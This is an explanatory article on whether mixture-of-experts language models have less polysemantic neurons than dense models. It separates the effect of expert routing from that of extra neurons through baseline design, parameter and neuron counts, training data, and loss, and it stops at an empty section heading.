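# Separating the effect of expert routing from the effect of extra parameters when comparing polysemanticity in sparse and dense models

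## Background: polysemantic neurons, superposition and expert layers

Interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. The smallest part researchers usually examine is the neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and is then called polysemantic. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters on any given piece of text, often look less polysemantic than neurons in conventional models. Sending different inputs to different groups of neurons could explain this, and so could having more neurons. Separating the two causes requires exact definitions and a carefully designed comparison.

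### Features and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard language model architecture, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get an output of the original length. The model adds this output to the token's running representation, called the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector between the two matrices.

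A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is inside a LaTeX formula". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and loosely settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

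A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses the word "unrelated" in its definition. The word matters because a neuron that fires on closing brackets in both LaTeX and Python is arguably monosemantic, while one that fires on closing brackets and on German verbs is polysemantic.

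The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from every other set of directions in the hidden space. This gives some reason to expect neurons to line up with features, because training favors placing features along those axes, but the effect is often too weak to align them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading explanation for this failure. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a model small enough to draw. The input x consists of five numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The model compresses the five numbers into a hidden vector h of two and then tries to reconstruct the originals:

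h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The five columns of W are the feature directions, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with a larger weight on the more important features.

When every feature is always present, the model gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

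Trigonometry shows why the pentagon works when only one feature is active. Its five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 alone is active at full strength, the reading along each direction is the cosine of its angle to feature 1: 1 for feature 1 itself, 0.31 for its two neighbors, and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbors' readings. The bias also shrinks feature 1's reading, but slightly longer feature directions can compensate. If features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both active at full strength, their readings are only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has a reading of 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, only feature 2 appears active.

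This false signal is called interference, and it does more harm the more often features occur together. If each of the five features is independently present in a tenth of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, that rises to 81%, and the interference outweighs the benefit of the pentagon arrangement.

At least four of the five features have a component along any axis through this pentagon, so if the two hidden dimensions were neurons, both would be heavily polysemantic. They are not strictly neurons because this toy model's hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so Elhage and colleagues trained a second toy model with ten features and five hidden neurons with a ReLU. Every neuron was monosemantic when features were present at least half the time, but when features were present 5% to 8% of the time, the model represented eight features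 with its five neurons, all of which were polysemantic.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a linear map recovers both exactly. Yet the first neuron's activation is 0.71 times the sum of the two features, and the second's is 0.71 times their difference. Both neurons respond to both features because the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

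For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the feature directions and by whether a decoder can read the features back, and leave neurons out of the definition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, draw the same distinction, but then use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition". With this shorthand, readers can easily mistake a claim about overlapping directions for a claim about neurons.

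This difference matters when comparing architectures. Extra neurons can reduce superposition by giving features more room, but they don't by themselves realign rotated features with the neuron axes. A study that measures overlap between feature directions and one that tests single neurons could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models, and both could be right.

### How an expert layer works

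A dense model uses all the neurons of its feed-forward layers on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits most or all of its feed-forward layers into separate small networks called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described the sparsely gated form of this layer, which has up to thousands of experts but runs only a handful on each example.

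For a token vector x and N experts E₁, …, E_N, the computation goes as follows.

1. The router computes one score per expert, typically by multiplying x by a learned matrix.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one. These are the gates g₁, …, g_N, and the gate of every expert that lost out is zero.
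4. Each selected expert processes x as an ordinary feed-forward layer would, and the layer adds up the results, each multiplied by its gate:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k is 2, the router selects experts 1 and 2. The softmax gives them gates of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). Experts 3 and 4 do not run. Designs vary, for example in whether they apply the softmax before or after the selection, but all use the weighted sum.

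The number of parameters in such a model is therefore ambiguous. It can mean total parameters, which are all those the model stores, or active parameters, which are those it uses on one token. The two numbers are essentially the same in a dense model, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes an MoE as decoupling them. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total number of experts, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. In the four-expert example it is 0.5.

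Production models go much further. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model stores 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on each token. Every feed-forward layer holds 384 routed experts, of which six run, plus one shared expert that always runs, and each expert has 3,072 neurons. One layer thus stores about 1.18 million neurons and uses 21,504 of them at a time, one in 55. (In the first three layers a fixed hash of the token's identity chooses the experts in place of a learned router, so routing need not depend on anything the model has worked out about the text.)

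### An expert layer as one wide, sparse layer

An MoE layer looks like a different kind of object from a dense layer, which would make it hard to say what a fair comparison is. Algebra removes most of the difficulty. Write z⁽ⁱ⁾ for the hidden vector of expert i and V⁽ⁱ⁾ for the matrix that turns it into that expert's output, so that Eᵢ(x) = V⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

y = g₁V⁽¹⁾z⁽¹⁾ + … + g_N V⁽ᴺ⁾z⁽ᴺ⁾ = Vz

where V places the matrices V⁽¹⁾, …, V⁽ᴺ⁾ side by side, and z stacks the scaled hidden vectors g₁z⁽¹⁾, …, g_N z⁽ᴺ⁾ into one long vector. This is the formula for a single feed-forward layer with as many neurons as all the experts together. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, derived it by treating the experts as chunks of one large memory, and Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, took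 it as the reason to expect interpretable neurons from an MoE.

Suppose each of the four experts above has four neurons, and together they replace a dense layer of eight neurons. The joined vector z has sixteen entries. The first four are expert 1's activations times 0.73, and the next four are expert 2's times 0.27. The remaining eight are zero, whatever activations those neurons' input weights would have produced. Eight of the sixteen neurons process the token, the same number as in the dense layer. An MoE is therefore both wider and more sparsely active than the dense layer it replaces. In DeepSeek's model, 54 of every 55 entries are zero.

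If every gate is set to one, the formula becomes that of an ordinary dense layer with sixteen neurons. An MoE layer therefore differs from a dense layer with the same neurons only in its gates and the router's few parameters.

The gates do impose sparsity, though, on whole blocks of neurons at once. In an ordinary wide layer, each neuron's activation depends on its own weights, but Liu and colleagues point out that all the neurons in an MoE block share one gate, which a separate router sets. Two neurons in the same expert therefore switch on and off together, even when their features have little in common. Within a selected expert, nothing forces any activation to zero, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason why ordinary experts can still be polysemantic.

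The identity also does not determine which number counts as a neuron's activation. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) applies the gate to the neuron's output weights and leaves the activation unscaled, which gives the same layer output. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a neuron's contribution as the product of gate, activation and output weights. A neuron can be strongly active inside its expert but contribute little to the layer if the expert's gate is small.

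### Two explanations for cleaner neurons

Since an MoE is both wider and sparser, there are two candidate explanations for its neurons being less polysemantic.

According to the capacity explanation, features have less need to share neurons when a model has more of them. If the pentagon model had five hidden dimensions instead of two, every feature could have its own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats capacity as a budget in which each feature receives between zero and one dimension's worth and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, fewer features receive only part of one. Routing plays no part in this explanation, so a dense model with the same number of neurons should benefit just as much. Widening dense layers has indeed produced more interpretable neurons in experiments.

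The size of the benefit is harder to predict. A real network leaves out many rare features, and it may use extra neurons to represent those instead of separating the features it already has. Elhage and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition would shrink, stay the same or grow as models get bigger.

The routing explanation has two parts. The simpler one is about interference, and the other is about the amount of computation. If the router sends German text to one expert and chemistry to another, the features of the two subjects never share a hidden vector, so a feature of one subject can't make a feature of the other look active there. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a toy MoE with three experts, one of which runs on each input. A table of the overlaps between its features splits into separate blocks, one per expert, with no interference between blocks.

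That guarantee does not cover features that share an expert, which can still interfere with each other. It also does not cover the layer's output, where the outputs of all the experts that run are combined. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that every selected expert in a standard MoE contributes to every coordinate of the layer's output. When they had a language model judge how specific the meaning of each output coordinate was, their standard MoE scored lower than a dense model (0.268 against 0.375). Output coordinates are not neurons, so this does not contradict the finding of cleaner expert neurons, but it shows that features routing separates inside the experts can be mixed again in the layer's output.

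The second strand comes from the discussion of mixture of experts in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition is useful for a fixed number of neurons because it lets a small network do roughly the work of a larger monosemantic one. But the scarce resource is computation rather than neurons. In a dense layer the two go together, since every neuron requires the same arithmetic on every token, whether or not it is active. A neuron devoted to Harry Potter would be inactive on nearly all text but still be computed for every token, so it is more efficient for it to represent other features too.

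An MoE weakens that link by not running idle experts. In the limiting case, a model would compute only the neurons that fire. Splitting a neuron that responds to features A and B into one neuron for each would then add no computation if A and B never occur together, because the two new neurons would fire exactly as often in total as the old one did. The split would add computation only when A and B coincide, and on those inputs the shared neuron already suffered interference. From this Elhage and colleagues concluded that MoE models should have less superposition. They called the limiting case probably too optimistic, since real experts switch on in whole blocks, and the experiments they cite in support of their conclusion were preliminary.

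The argument from computational savings depends partly on capacity. Training minimizes prediction error and does not penalize the model for computation. The savings instead let designers add neurons without increasing computation, and those neurons reduce polysemanticity by adding capacity. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect less polysemanticity than in a dense model with as many neurons. Any remaining advantage would have to come from the gates themselves, for instance through reduced interference. The gates might not provide an advantage at all, because a feature that occurs in all kinds of text may need a neuron in many experts, and the duplicates use capacity that a dense layer would have free.

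### What the usual comparison leaves open

The usual comparison cannot separate these explanations because it changes both routing and total parameter count. Researchers normally compare an MoE with an active-matched dense baseline, a dense model with as many parameters as the MoE uses on one token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) match their models this way in *The Expert Strikes Back* and acknowledge the MoE's larger total as a possible confounder. Matching on active parameters is sensible for comparing what models achieve with a given amount of compute, but it guarantees that the MoE has more neurons in total.

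The dense model and standard MoE of Mankash and colleagues perform nearly the same number of multiplications per token, 133.2 million and 137.8 million, but the dense model stores 103.5 million parameters and the MoE stores 363.7 million. The gap is wider within a feed-forward layer, where the dense model has 455 neurons and the MoE has 6,144, divided into 768 experts of eight neurons each. A difference in polysemanticity between two such models could come from the MoE having thirteen times as many neurons, from its router running 38 of the 768 experts, or from both.

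The missing piece is a total-matched dense baseline, a dense model with as many parameters as the MoE stores. Let P be any measure of polysemanticity. Then

P(active-matched dense) − P(MoE) = [P(active-matched dense) − P(total-matched dense)] + [P(total-matched dense) − P(MoE)]

The first bracket is the capacity effect, the change from adding neurons or parameters without routing. The second is the routing effect, the change from adding routing while keeping stored capacity the same. An experiment without the total-matched model measures only the sum of the two, so the routing effect could be large, zero or negative.

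## Deciding what to hold fixed: active parameters, total parameters and neurons

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) introduced OLMoE-1B-7B, an open MoE that stores 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them on each token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so it can match either OLMoE's active count or its total count, but not both. Separating the effect of capacity from the effect of routing therefore requires two dense models, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion.

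### What each baseline can show

The small dense model is the baseline matched to the MoE on active parameters, and the large dense model is the baseline matched on total parameters. The capacity effect is the small dense model's polysemanticity score minus the large one's, and the routing effect is the large dense model's score minus the MoE's.

Suppose polysemanticity is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more polysemantic. The small dense model scores 0.60 and the MoE scores 0.40, a gap of 0.20. If the large dense model scores 0.45, capacity explains 0.15 of the gap and routing explains 0.05. If it scores 0.40, capacity explains the whole gap. If it scores 0.30, the capacity effect is 0.30 and the routing effect is −0.10, so the MoE's neurons are more polysemantic than those of a dense model with the same number of total parameters. A researcher who trained only the small dense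 model and the MoE would see the same 0.20 gap in all three cases.

Comparing the MoE with the small dense model is still enough for an engineer who wants the cleanest neurons for a given amount of computation per token, because the extra parameters are part of what an MoE offers at that level of computation. Comparing the MoE with only the large dense model shows a researcher whether the MoE's neurons are cleaner than extra parameters alone would make them, but not how much of the MoE's lead over the small dense model comes from routing.

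The large dense model's score enters the two effects with opposite signs. If an unlucky training run puts that score 0.03 too high, the capacity effect comes out 0.03 too small and the routing effect 0.03 too large, while their sum stays right. That error would be more than half of the 0.05 routing effect in the first case. Repeated training runs therefore matter most for the large dense model, which also takes the most compute to train.

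The split also depends on the order of the steps, since the decomposition adds stored parameters first and routing second. A researcher could instead add routing first, by training an MoE that stores only as many parameters as the small dense model, and then enlarge that MoE. If routing has a larger effect in large models than in small ones, the two orders give different routing effects, and the researcher would need this fourth model to detect the difference.

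Moving from the large dense model to the MoE adds routing but also reduces computation per token, from 6.9 billion active parameters to 1.3 billion, a factor of 5.3. (Herbst and colleagues put the factor at seven, which is what the rounded model names suggest.) This drop could raise or lower polysemanticity. With fewer neurons available for each token, features that occur together may have to share neurons, but a model that computes less may also represent fewer features, which reduces the need for sharing. A dense model that computes less also stores less, so separating the effect of this drop from that of routing requires comparisons between MoEs.

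### Counting parameters and neurons

Matching models on size requires counting the same things in each. Most of the models in these comparisons use a feed-forward layer known as SwiGLU, in which neuron j computes

h_j = Swish(u_j · x) × (v_j · x)

Here x is the token's vector in the residual stream, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron has two input vectors, u_j and v_j, and one output vector. Each has length d, the width of the residual stream, so the neuron has 3d weights. In the older design, a neuron has only one input vector and therefore 2d weights, so the same number of weights makes 1.5 times as many neurons.

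SwiGLU also makes it easy to count neurons twice. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMo* that the SwiGLU function in their dense 7-billion-parameter model multiplies 22,016 input values in pairs and returns 11,008. The model therefore has 11,008 neurons per layer.

For an MoE with L layers and N experts per layer, of which k run, and with m neurons in each expert, the counts are:

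feed-forward weights stored = 3dmNL

feed-forward weights used on one token = 3dmkL

*Efficiently Editing Mixture-of-Experts Models with Compressed Experts* (2025) calculates OLMoE's active parameter count. Each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 1,024 weights, and eight experts run in each of 16 layers, which gives 805 million. Attention, embeddings and the rest add about 475 million, for a total of 1.28 billion. Counting all 64 experts per layer instead of the eight active ones gives 6.44 billion expert weights and 6.9 billion parameters overall.

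The router's weights count toward both active and total parameters, because the router scores every expert on every token. It has d weights per expert, and each expert has 3dm, so the router is 1/(3m) the size of the experts. For OLMoE's experts of 1,024 neurons, that is 0.03%, or 2.1 million weights in the whole model. For SwiGLU experts of eight neurons, the expert size in Mankash and colleagues' MoE, it would be about 4%, enough to matter when matching parameter counts carefully. Bias terms matter less, because each neuron has one bias and thousands of weights, and the OLMo models have no biases.

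The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, can badly distort a parameter match between small models. The smallest models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) have a residual width of 48. Without embeddings, the sparsest of them has 5.3 million total parameters and 0.11 million active ones, a ratio of 48. With embeddings, it has 15.0 million total and 9.7 million active, a ratio of 1.5. A researcher could match a dense model to the 15.0 million largely by widening the residual stream, which enlarges the embedding table and adds few neurons. It is safer to match the parameters outside the embeddings and report the counts both with and without them.

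All of these formulas assume that the model uses its experts. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, found that without an extra loss term to encourage balanced use, most layers of an MoE with one active expert per token sent nearly all tokens to a single expert within 100 training steps. Muennighoff and colleagues saw much the same in the first layer of a model trained without such a term. A layer that has collapsed this way stores many experts but has the working capacity of one, so a dense model with the same total parameters has far more usable neurons. Any comparison should therefore report how evenly the router spreads tokens.

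### Three times as many neurons at the same size

The OLMo family seems well suited to the two-baseline design. Muennighoff and colleagues chose OLMoE's size to match the dense OLMo-7B in total parameters and the dense OLMo-1B in active parameters. Herbst and colleagues used the family to control for total parameters, and took OLMoE's better single-neuron probing results as evidence that routing matters more than raw capacity. However, models with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons.

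| | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | active-matched dense | MoE | total-matched dense |
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Residual width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Neurons per layer | 8,192 | 65,536 (8,192 active) | 11,008 |
| Neurons in all layers | 131,072 | 1,048,576 (131,072 active) | 352,256 |
| Weights per neuron | 6,144 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Feed-forward weights | 0.81 billion | 6.44 billion (0.81 billion active) | 4.33 billion |
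| All parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | 6.9 billion |

OLMo-1B has exactly as many neurons as OLMoE uses on one token. OLMo-7B matches OLMoE's total parameters but has only a third as many neurons. Most of the shortfall arises because OLMo-7B's residual stream is 4,096 wide, twice the width of OLMoE's, so each of its neurons has twice as many weights. (Groeneveld and colleagues give the width as 4,086 in one table and 4,096 in another, but only 4,096 divides evenly among the model's 32 attention heads.) The rest comes from attention and embeddings, which take up about 2.6 billion of OLMo-7B's parameters but less than 0.5 billion of OLMoE's. That leaves OLMoE with 1.5 times as many feed-forward weights and, at half as many weights per neuron, three times as many neurons.

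The factor of three may understate the difference, because features compete for neurons within a layer and OLMoE stores six times as many neurons per layer as OLMo-7B. The gap is larger still relative to the width of the residual stream. OLMoE stores 32 neurons per residual dimension, compared with 4 in OLMo-1B and 2.7 in OLMo-7B. If a wider residual stream carries more features for the neurons to respond to, OLMo-7B could have more features per neuron than OLMo-1B, which would make OLMo-7B a poor test of the effect of extra capacity.

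This mismatch is not peculiar to OLMo. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, use a standard approximation for the parameters outside the embeddings. With r stored neurons per residual dimension, it reads

total parameters ≈ (4 + 3r)d²L

where the 4 stands for attention and the 3r for the feed-forward weights. The model has rdL neurons. If two models have the same total and the same ratio of width to depth, solving for d shows that their neuron counts are proportional to r/(4 + 3r)^(2/3). Putting in 32 for OLMoE and 2.7 for OLMo-7B predicts 2.9 times as many neurons in the MoE, close to the true 3.0. For large r, the count grows with the cube root of r, so an MoE with eight times as many stored neurons per dimension would have roughly twice the advantage. The trend towards sparser MoEs therefore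 makes an ordinary total-matched baseline a steadily worse match for neurons.

### Keeping the MoE's width and depth

A dense model can match an MoE on both total parameters and neurons if it keeps the MoE's depth, residual width and attention layers, and changes only the number of neurons per feed-forward layer. For OLMoE, the large dense model would have 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 65,536 neurons per layer. It would have the same number of parameters as the MoE, except for the router's 2.1 million weights. Each of its feed-forward layers is equivalent to an MoE layer with every gate set to one.

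Muennighoff and colleagues have already trained two of the three models in this design. Before settling on OLMoE's configuration, they trained a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer and an MoE with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, eight of them active, on 130 billion tokens with otherwise identical settings. They compared the models' training speed and benchmark scores, but not their neurons. Only the dense model with 65,536 neurons per layer remains to be trained.

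Wael trained all three kinds of model on short children's stories but let the residual width vary, from 256 in the MoE to 320 in the small dense model and 384 in the large one. The dense models match the MoE's active and total parameter counts to within 1%, but not its neuron counts. The small dense model has 4,480 neurons, about half the 8,192 that the MoE uses per token, and the large one has 6,912, compared with 16,384 in the whole MoE. The large dense model also has 4.6 million fewer feed-forward weights than the MoE, and 3.8 million of those parameters went into a bigger embedding table instead. At a width of 256, dense layers of 2,048 and 4,096 neurons would have matched the MoE's active and total counts of both parameters (14.8 and 21.1 million) and neurons.

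With 32 neurons per residual dimension, the dense model in this design is far from the proportions that developers choose, and it probably predicts text less well than a better-proportioned model of the same size. It also takes a lot of compute because it runs all 65,536 neurons on every token. Its neurons might also be unusual because of its shape, and training a conventionally shaped large model as well would help test this. If the MoE's neurons are cleaner than those of both dense models, neither the neuron count nor the odd shape can explain the difference. If they are cleaner than only the conventional model's, having more neurons is the likelier explanation.

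Released model families seldom include the wide version, because developers change more than width when they enlarge a model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has twice the layers and twice the width of the 1-billion-parameter model, and trains on batches twice as large.

Two MoEs with nearly the same active and total parameters can also differ by about a factor of two in neurons. Liew and colleagues trained three such MoEs, each with 43 experts per layer and four active, but with 16, 8 and 4 layers. From their dimensions, the deepest has about 41,000 neurons and the shallowest about 21,000. Their losses differed by roughly 1% at most, and the eight-layer model did best. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 controlled experiments, reports that the number of active experts and the proportion of always-active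 shared experts also affect performance. A result from one MoE and its two baselines therefore applies to that MoE's configuration, and may not carry over to another of the same size.

### Data, training and the type of neuron

The released OLMo models differ in more than size. OLMoE was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens and OLMo-1B on about 2 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also changed the normalization layers, the initialization, the batch size and an optimizer setting because they expected each change to make training better or more stable. Any of these differences could affect how features line up with neurons, and comparing the released models can't separate their effects.

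The training text differs too. GitHub code makes up about 13% of Dolma, the dataset used to train the original OLMo models, while StarCoder code makes up 2.5% of OLMoE's data. OLMoE's data also include 21 billion tokens of LaTeX source from arXiv, which is not among the sources listed for the original Dolma. (Later OLMo releases used a revised mixture.) These differences matter because more than half of the 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues tested come from LaTeX and code. A model trained on a lot of LaTeX may be more likely to have a dedicated neuron for "inside a fraction", whether or not it has a router.

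Expert neurons train on fewer tokens than dense neurons, even when both models are trained on the same data. When eight of 64 experts run for each token, an expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average. In the controlled run on 130 billion tokens, every neuron in the dense model trained on all 130 billion, while a typical expert neuron trained on about 16 billion. It is unclear whether less training makes a neuron more or less polysemantic. Training the MoE on more tokens would narrow the difference, but then the MoE as a whole would have been trained on more text than the dense model. The practical choice is to keep the tokens equal and score all the models at several points during training. If the routing effect keeps its sign and rough size throughout, unequal training per neuron is unlikely to have caused it.

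The models being compared should also use the same type of neuron. Eleven of the twelve models that Herbst and colleagues examined use SwiGLU or a close variant, but the dense Pythia-12B uses GELU. A GELU neuron's activation depends on one projection of the residual stream, while a SwiGLU neuron multiplies two, so it can respond to a combination of properties. Its output can also be strongly positive for one feature and strongly negative for another. There is little reason to expect the two types to be equally polysemantic in otherwise identical models.

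MoEs usually train with the balancing term described above, which has no counterpart in dense models. This term pushes the router to use all experts about equally, so it can split a common kind of text among several experts even when a single expert would handle it best. The measured routing effect therefore includes the effect of the balancing that makes routing work.

### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It matters when comparing polysemanticity because two models with the same number of neurons may represent different numbers of features. A weaker model's neurons may be less polysemantic because the model distinguishes fewer things, or they may appear more polysemantic because it represents the tested concepts poorly. In either case, a difference in polysemanticity could reflect how well the models predict text rather than how they are built.

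Wael measured loss for an MoE and both dense baselines. The MoE had four experts per layer, two of them active. Each model was trained three times, from different random seeds, on 426 million tokens.

| | Small dense | MoE | Large dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 14.89 million | 14.77 million | 21.06 million |
| Total parameters | 14.89 million | 21.06 million | 21.06 million |
| Validation loss | 1.6545 | 1.5788 | 1.5608 |

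The same decomposition works for loss as for polysemanticity. The MoE's loss is 0.076 lower than the small dense model's. The capacity effect lowers loss by 0.094 and the routing effect raises it by 0.018, so adding the same storage to a dense model helps more than the MoE does. The ordering was the same for all three seeds. The active-matched comparison can therefore be misleading, because a researcher with only the small dense model could have credited routing with the improvement when routing made loss slightly worse at equal storage. Polysemanticity may not behave the same way, and Wael did not measure it.

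The size of the routing effect also depends on when training stops. As training went on, the MoE's lead over the small dense model grew, and its deficit against the large one shrank but never disappeared.

Other work has found that MoEs can outperform dense models of the same total size. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs under Strictly Equal Resource*, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, MoEs that used between roughly 15% and 48% of their parameters per token beat a dense model with the same total size and training compute, and the best used about 20%. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also concludes that MoEs can outperform dense models under a limit on memory or total parameters.

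These results do not contradict Wael's, because the studies held different things fixed. Wael trained all models on the same tokens, so the large dense model, with 43% more active parameters, also got more computation. Li and colleagues equalized the computation. An MoE that uses a fifth of its parameters needs less computation per token, so it trained on about 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. When they doubled the dense model's compute, it moved slightly ahead of the best MoE.

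Equal compute thus means unequal data, unless the MoE trains on the same text several times. Li and colleagues tried that too, and report that the MoEs still beat the dense models. However, after fine-tuning, their best 7-billion-parameter MoE scored 32.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when trained on fresh text but 24.6% when trained on repeated text. Since repetition changes what a model learns, it may also change which features its neurons represent, so equal tokens is the simpler condition for a study of polysemanticity. Li and colleagues have made all their checkpoints public, so researchers could score neurons in matched pairs without training any models. They would first have to count the neurons, because Li and colleagues gave their MoEs about 22 stored neurons per residual dimension, compared with 2.8 in the dense models they started from. By the formula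 above, the MoEs have about 2.5 times as many neurons at the same total size and proportions.

Researchers can also hold loss fixed by comparing checkpoints at which the two models predict equally well. In the controlled run by Muennighoff and colleagues, the MoE reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. Comparing the models at that point removes the difference in performance, but the MoE has then trained on far fewer tokens. The comparison therefore works best as a second test alongside one at equal tokens, because a routing effect that appears in both is hard to attribute to a difference in loss or in training tokens. Loss should be measured on the same held-out text for both models, because models trained on different data mixtures predict different texts well.

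Comparisons usually match models on active parameters, which can pair models of very different ability. Muennighoff and colleagues report MMLU scores of 32.1% for OLMo-1B, 54.1% for OLMoE and 54.9% for OLMo-7B. OLMo-1B, which matches OLMoE on active parameters, scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, while OLMo-7B, which matches it on total parameters, scores about the same as OLMoE. Part of OLMoE's lead over OLMo-1B comes from better data and longer training, but Liew and colleagues found a similar pattern under controlled conditions. Across MoEs of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, total parameters alone accounted for 93% of the variation in loss (on a logarithmic scale), and active parameters alone for 64%.

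Models with the same average loss can still differ greatly on particular kinds of task. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Malach and colleagues (2024) trained dense models and MoEs to memorize random phone books. The MoEs memorized as much as dense models with the same total parameters, even when only two of 64 experts ran. But dense models were better than MoEs with the same total parameters at finding the shortest path through a graph of 50 nodes. Widening the dense models helped a great deal on this task, while adding experts to an MoE of fixed width helped little. Similarly, after pretraining on ordinary text and mathematics, MoEs matched dense models of equal total size on questions about world knowledge but fell short on commonsense and mathematics.

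By that evidence, a dense model with the same total number of parameters as an MoE is about as good at recalling stored facts and better at reasoning. A feature such as "this is the name of a French city" is more like the phone-book task, and one such as "this step follows from the previous one" is more like the graph tasks. If a study finds cleaner neurons in the MoE only for features of the second kind, the MoE may simply represent those features less fully. Reporting loss separately on the kinds of text the tested concepts come from would show whether the two models handle those concepts equally well.

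## Estimating what extra neurons do without routing

The capacity effect is a difference between two dense models, so researchers can study it without training an MoE. Extra neurons usually make a network less polysemantic, but how much less depends on how the network uses them.

### A feature's share of a dimension

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. If w_i is the direction of feature i, then

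C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The numerator is the feature's overlap with itself, squared. The denominator is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. Capacity is 1 when no other direction overlaps w_i and falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. A feature that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0.

If two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With a second dimension, they can move to (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Features can also share a dimension unequally. In one dimension, directions of 1 and −0.5 give capacities of 0.8 and 0.2.

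Shi and colleagues calculate how much error the second dimension removes when features are either 0 or 1 and each is present independently with probability p. A ReLU readout recovers both features from the single number unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the readout misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p², or 0.005 when p is 0.05, and the second dimension removes all of it.

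But suppose the network does not represent a third feature that is just as common and important. Leaving it out adds p, or 0.05, to the error. Giving it the new dimension removes ten times as much error as separating the first two features would, so training favors leaving the pair as it is.

Adding neurons can leave superposition just as common, at any scale. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* solves for the best allocation in a toy model whose neurons square their inputs. Features more important than some threshold λ get a full dimension each, those less important than 2λ/(k − 1) are not represented, and those in between share dimensions. Here k is the features' kurtosis, which is high for features that are rarely present. Adding dimensions lowers λ. Suppose that k is 11 and that the i-th most important feature has importance 1/i. With about 200 dimensions, the 100 most important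 features get one each and the next 400 share the rest. With 400 dimensions, 200 features get one each and 800 share the rest. In both cases, four in five represented features share dimensions. Under these assumptions, width reduces superposition only once the supply of useful features runs out.

Capacity also does not describe individual neurons. It depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so perpendicular features keep a capacity of 1 even when they are rotated away from the neuron axes.

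### More neurons from the same weights

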